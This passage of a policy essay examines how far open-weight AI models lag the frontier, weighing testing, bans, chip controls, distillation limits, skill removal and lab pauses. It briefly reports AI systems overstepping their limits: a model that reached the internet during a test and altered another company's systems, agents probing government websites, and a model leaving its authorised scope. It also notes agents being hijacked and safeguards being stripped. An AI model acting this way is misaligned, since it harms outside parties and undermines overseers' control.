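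ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) notes that exporters have had to register transfers of the listed technologies since the day of the announcement. Public comments closed on 15 November, and the ban on exporting hacking tools was still a proposal when Ding and Anderson wrote their article that month. By then, Alibaba had released the newest version of its flagship Qwen model without weights. If other Chinese developers do the same, the lag will grow regardless of the final rule.

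### Testing before release

In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order setting up a voluntary programme in which AI companies submit advanced models for government review. At a closed meeting on 4 August, officials told American companies that the programme wouldn't cover Chinese open-weight models, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. CNN's *Open vs. closed* (2026) reports that the programme excludes all open models, "at least for now". Both reports rely on unnamed sources, and the programme's framework may remain private.

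The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, does apply to open models. It exempts open-source developers from some duties unless their model poses a systemic risk, which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in China's draft. Developers of such models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Özcan and colleagues note that the voluntary code accompanying the Act concentrates on safeguards and documentation before release, because developers can't easily monitor an open-weight model afterwards.

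MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, argues that excluding open-weight models from the American review makes little sense. Meta's closed Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet during a test and altered an outside company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of its successor, Muse Spark 1.2, and MacCarthy sees no reason why that should exempt it from testing.

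A common objection is that testing an open model's safeguards is pointless because users can remove them. MacCarthy replies that people can also get around a closed model's safeguards, though a closed provider can patch them. The objection is also weaker if testers remove the refusals first and measure what the model can do without them, because the results then predict the capabilities users will have, at least until somebody improves the model.

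Testing a model adds only a few weeks to the lag if the model passes. Blocking models that fail adds more, but somebody has to enforce the block. MacCarthy thinks the US could do this through the large cloud companies and platforms like Hugging Face. That would work best for models too big to run on home computers. It would also work better on careless people than on terrorists, because somebody who just wants a cheap assistant is unlikely to go looking for banned weights.

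It would not work on hosts outside American jurisdiction, so MacCarthy wants China to cooperate. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, agrees that testing must be global to be effective. In a July 2026 post on Anthropic's website, he calls for mandatory tests of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. He thinks China might agree to limited cooperation against AI-designed biological weapons because they threaten China too.

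David Sacks, the White House adviser, dismisses a testing agency as "a DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licences. He predicts long queues and a handicap against China, which he thinks won't adopt the same constraints (Fortune, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI*, 2026). His point about China is a problem for any American scheme that covers only American models. The US would also face the constitutional question of whether model weights are speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the answer unclear and recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing regime regardless.

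### The ban Washington considered

After Kimi K3 came out in July, the Trump administration considered restricting Chinese open-weight models. The options included sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with the developers, according to The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, which summarises New York Times reporting. The administration backed off after technology companies objected. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October it had not blacklisted any of these developers over distillation.

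Amodei opposes banning American businesses from using the models. He argues that a ban would do nothing about misuse, since bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. His argument is convincing for deliberate misuse but less so for recklessness, because ordinary businesses can be careless and most would obey a ban. Many would probably switch to closed models, which are more capable, and the best of which are much harder to hijack. But closed providers do little to stop a well-meaning customer from delegating too much to an agent. The lag is reassuring only if reckless users stay on weaker models, and a ban could move them to stronger ones.

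The US has acted more forcefully against closed models. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to let any foreign person use Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Khawam (2026) recounts in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that Anthropic switched both models off worldwide because it couldn't check every user's nationality. While they were off, the best closed model customers could use was closer in capability to the best open one.

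The main bill on open models, Representative Gabe Evans's Open-Source AI Leadership Act, advanced in Congress on 1 September. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes it as promoting American open models while publicising the risks of Chinese ones. Global Times' *Geopolitics can’t give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks*, an editorial in a Chinese state newspaper, calls this a double standard. If the bill leads to better American open models, it will tend to narrow the gap.

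### The case for open releases

Nvidia's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (24 July 2026) is the technology companies' main statement. Its 25 original signatories, which include Microsoft, Meta and Hugging Face, admit that developers lose control of weights once they publish them and that modified versions are hard to trace, but they oppose prohibiting open models. They argue that open models let more people find and fix flaws, that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect, and that defenders need models comparable to the attackers'. Hugging Face's reliance on GLM-5.2 after the July attack supports the last point.

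The letter had 235 signatories by 2 August (Willison, *Open letters about AI development*, 2026). OpenAI and Google signed, leaving Anthropic as the only frontier lab that declined (Axios, *Anthropic's lonely island*, 2026). Amodei agrees with the letter on competition and customer control, and calls open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He disputes the claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and wants tests to settle the question.

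Both camps have money at stake. Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models, and Microsoft and Google sell access to some of them. Closed developers face price competition from open models, and critics such as Sacks suspect them of wanting rules that would keep rivals out (Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026)). OpenAI's position is especially unclear. It signed the letter, but the New York Times reported that it was privately lobbying to restrict Chinese open models, according to The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*.

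An article in Just Security argues that shutting down American open-weight development would push users worldwide towards Chinese models without slowing Chinese progress. The December figures fit this, since the best open model would have been just as close to the frontier without any American releases.

The Manhattan Institute proposes giving American labs the antitrust exemption they want so that they can cooperate against theft and distillation. In return, the labs would publish capable open-weight versions of their models on a predictable schedule, once each had passed an independent risk evaluation. The Institute wants these releases to be strong enough to beat Chinese models and safe enough to publish, and thinks this is possible, but only narrowly.

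American open-weight models as strong as the best Chinese ones would leave the lag about the same, and stronger ones would shrink it. But the American models might be more reliable. The Manhattan Institute cites a 2025 CAISI test in which agents built on DeepSeek were, on average, 12 times more likely to be hijacked than agents built on GPT-5 or Opus 4. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss resisted hijacking at least as well as every DeepSeek model. A careless user who switched from an easily hijacked open model to a more resistant one would be safer, even if both were equally capable. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) calls for the US to make safer open-weight models a national priority.

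### Chips and distillation

Chip controls and measures against distillation both make it more expensive for an open-weight developer to catch up. If the lag depends only on computing power, then

lag ≈ h × log₂(R)

where R is the leader's effective computing power divided by the follower's, and h is the time it takes for the computation needed for a given capability to halve.

Many open-weight developers have about a tenth of the leaders' computing power, according to Epoch AI, so R would be 10. If distillation triples what they get out of their chips, R would fall to about 3.3, and the measured lag of three to ten months would imply that h is between 1.7 and 5.8 months. Halving the developers' computing power would then add h to the lag, or about two to six months. Ending distillation would return R to 10 and add about three to nine months.

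These estimates are crude. The threefold effect of distillation is an assumption, and skill and data matter as well as computing power. Neither policy is likely to succeed completely, so the real gains would probably be smaller.

The Commerce Department's November rule is the newest attempt to restrict China's access to advanced chips. It limits what foreign data centres can rent to Chinese companies and requires licences for chip exports to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*. The economist Haishi Li, quoted in *U.S. moves to prevent China from remotely accessing advanced semi-conductor chips* (Pak, 2026), expects the rule to slow Chinese AI companies but to be "great news" for Chinese chipmakers, which gain the whole domestic market. The consultant Paul Triolo says those chipmakers can't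 meet demand yet but might start to in 2027. The rule could therefore lengthen the lag for a year or two and matter less after that.

China's foreign ministry accused the US of breaking understandings between the two countries and promised "necessary measures" in response. Chip controls could therefore make China less likely to agree to global testing. MacCarthy, however, thinks the two governments can cooperate on narrow technical risks while they argue about exports.

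Closed developers can act against distillation without waiting for a law. Zhou reports that in October Anthropic introduced "preserved thinking", a feature that stops customers from editing a conversation's history. Such edits can be used to extract Claude's reasoning, but the feature also blocks customers who edit for ordinary reasons. Anthropic also stopped older models from accessing some material from newer ones. The signatories of the July letter accept targeted legal action against unlawful copying but oppose rules against distillation in general, because developers routinely use it on their own models.

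Securing the weights of closed models reduces the risk that a leak will suddenly narrow the gap. In the earlier hypothetical example of five labs, halving each lab's yearly risk of a leak would lower the chance of at least one leak in six months from 12% to 6%.

### Leaving dangerous skills out

A developer can also publish a model that is good at most things but bad at hacking. The lag then grows in hacking but stays the same in general ability, which is closer to what most people who worry about open-weight agents want.

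Some Chinese developers have started to reduce their models' hacking skills before release. Ding and Anderson report that Tencent did this with Hy4 and that Moonshot took a similar approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Xiaojian Li, who founded the safety company Fangcun AI, considers removing hacking material from the training data a good balance of cost and effectiveness, but says no method eliminates the risk. Outsiders would need to test these models to know how much skill the developers removed. Removing hacking skills also doesn't make an agent reliable, and Kimi K3.1 Pro is still easy to hijack.

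Özcan and colleagues describe several methods for making such changes last:

- **Unlearning** tries to erase chosen knowledge from a trained model while keeping the rest. Nobody yet knows whether it can scale up or whether more training will bring the knowledge back.
- **Tampering Attack Resistance** trains a model so that its safeguards survive attempts to remove them.
- **Deep-Lock** encrypts the parameters so that only people with a key can modify the model.

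They consider all of these promising but at an early stage. Amodei also mentions research by Anthropic and the company AE Studio on modular training as a possible way to make open-weight models safer.

Anyone with the weights can try to restore a missing skill, and one person who succeeds can publish the result. A criminal has good reason to restore the skill or look for a version that has it, but someone who wants an agent to sort their email doesn't. Leaving skills out should therefore protect better against recklessness than against misuse. If a careless user's agent goes wrong, it will lack the skill to break into other people's computers, unless the user happened to download a modified version.

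Careless users can still weaken a model's safety training by accident. Özcan and colleagues cite a study in which well-meant, ordinary fine-tuning did this, and standard tests often missed the damage. Leaving out hacking skills also makes a model less useful to defenders, who need to understand attacks. Hugging Face might have had more trouble in July if Z.ai had left those skills out of GLM-5.2.

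### Are a few months worth having?

Kapoor and Narayanan think governments should put most of their effort into measures other than restrictions. Their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute responds to the journalist Derek Thompson, who had argued that AI's unpredictable dangers justify extraordinary government action. They write that publicly available models are "at most a few months" behind the frontier, so restrictions can gain no more time than that.

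They also expect restrictions to grow. Nuclear non-proliferation was enforceable partly because bombs need enriched uranium, while the methods for building AI are widely known. A government that seriously wanted to keep AI capabilities scarce would have to require licenses for open-weight models, then for API access, and perhaps for the movement of researchers. A single breakthrough that made training cheaper could still defeat these controls. They recall that the US once restricted exports of encryption software, and that encryption became the basis of online banking after the US lifted most of those restrictions.

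They prefer resilience, which means making society better at withstanding and recovering from harm whatever its source. They want AI-assisted security testing for schools, hospitals and power grids, more rewards for people who report software flaws, and better screening of synthetic DNA orders. They point out that tools better than any human at finding flaws have been free for years, and that defenders have used them to make software safer. Resilience also helps with reckless use, because a hospital with good backups can recover from an attack by a criminal or a runaway agent.

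They concede that governments, especially the US government, have been slow to do this work. They also think well-run pre-release evaluations could give defenders more time, so they accept that a few months can be useful.

The value of a longer lag depends on how far along the defences are. In the earlier example of a software flaw that takes six and a half months to fix and patch everywhere, doubling the lag from three months to six would cut users' exposure from three and a half months to about two weeks. But if the software's maker hasn't started on a fix, the extra three months achieve nothing. A longer lag also doesn't help with flaws that open models can already work out from a published fix.

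In biology, Amodei warns that capable models might quickly help turn pandemic viruses into weapons, while defending against them would take years even in the best case. If so, defences begun when the capability appears will be late, even if the lag is three months longer. Preparation has to start well before the capability exists, and in the meantime keeping knowledge of how to make these weapons out of open models helps more than releasing the models slightly later.

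Kapoor and Narayanan's objection is strongest against a permanent licensing system, which would be expensive and intrusive for a gain of a few months. It is much weaker against a short hold like Z.ai's, which imposes little burden and gives developers time to warn the organisations most at risk.

### When frontier labs pause and open developers don't

Caution at the frontier can also shrink the gap. If closed developers stop for a while and open ones continue, the closed models reach the next capability later but the open ones may not:

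new lag = old lag − (1 − f) × length of pause

Here f is the share of the pause that also delays open developers, for example because they have no newer model to distill. If the lag is six months and all closed frontier developers pause for three, the lag shrinks to three months when f is zero and to four and a half when f is one half.

The pause delays the date when closed models cross the threshold, so customers of closed providers get dangerous agents later. Open models don't become dangerous any sooner, but unless somebody predicts the danger, society has less time to prepare between the first dangerous closed model and the first dangerous open one.

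OpenAI paused training or release plans several times in 2026. In August it announced that it had stopped part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. In September, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models after its agents probed government websites. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, then reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

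Pausing training and shelving a finished model have different effects. During a training pause, nobody learns what the next model can do. OpenAI had already tested GPT-6.1 Astra when it shelved the model, so it could have warned people about Astra's abilities months before an open equivalent existed. Distillers also couldn't query Astra while it was unreleased. Shelving it made the public frontier look closer to open models, but may have given people a longer useful warning if OpenAI shared what it had found.

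The pause's effect on the lag has been predicted but not measured, and a two-week pause by one company would be very hard to detect in data like this. Mozilla gives a gap of 5 ECI points on 1 September, compared with Epoch AI's average of 8. A pause would be expected to narrow the gap, but Kimi K3's release in July could explain the change by itself. OpenAI was also only one of several frontier developers, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the Progress Index in December.

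A longer pause by every frontier lab would have a larger effect and could eliminate most of a three-month lag. The lag would stay the same only if open-weight developers also paused, and the leading ones are in China.
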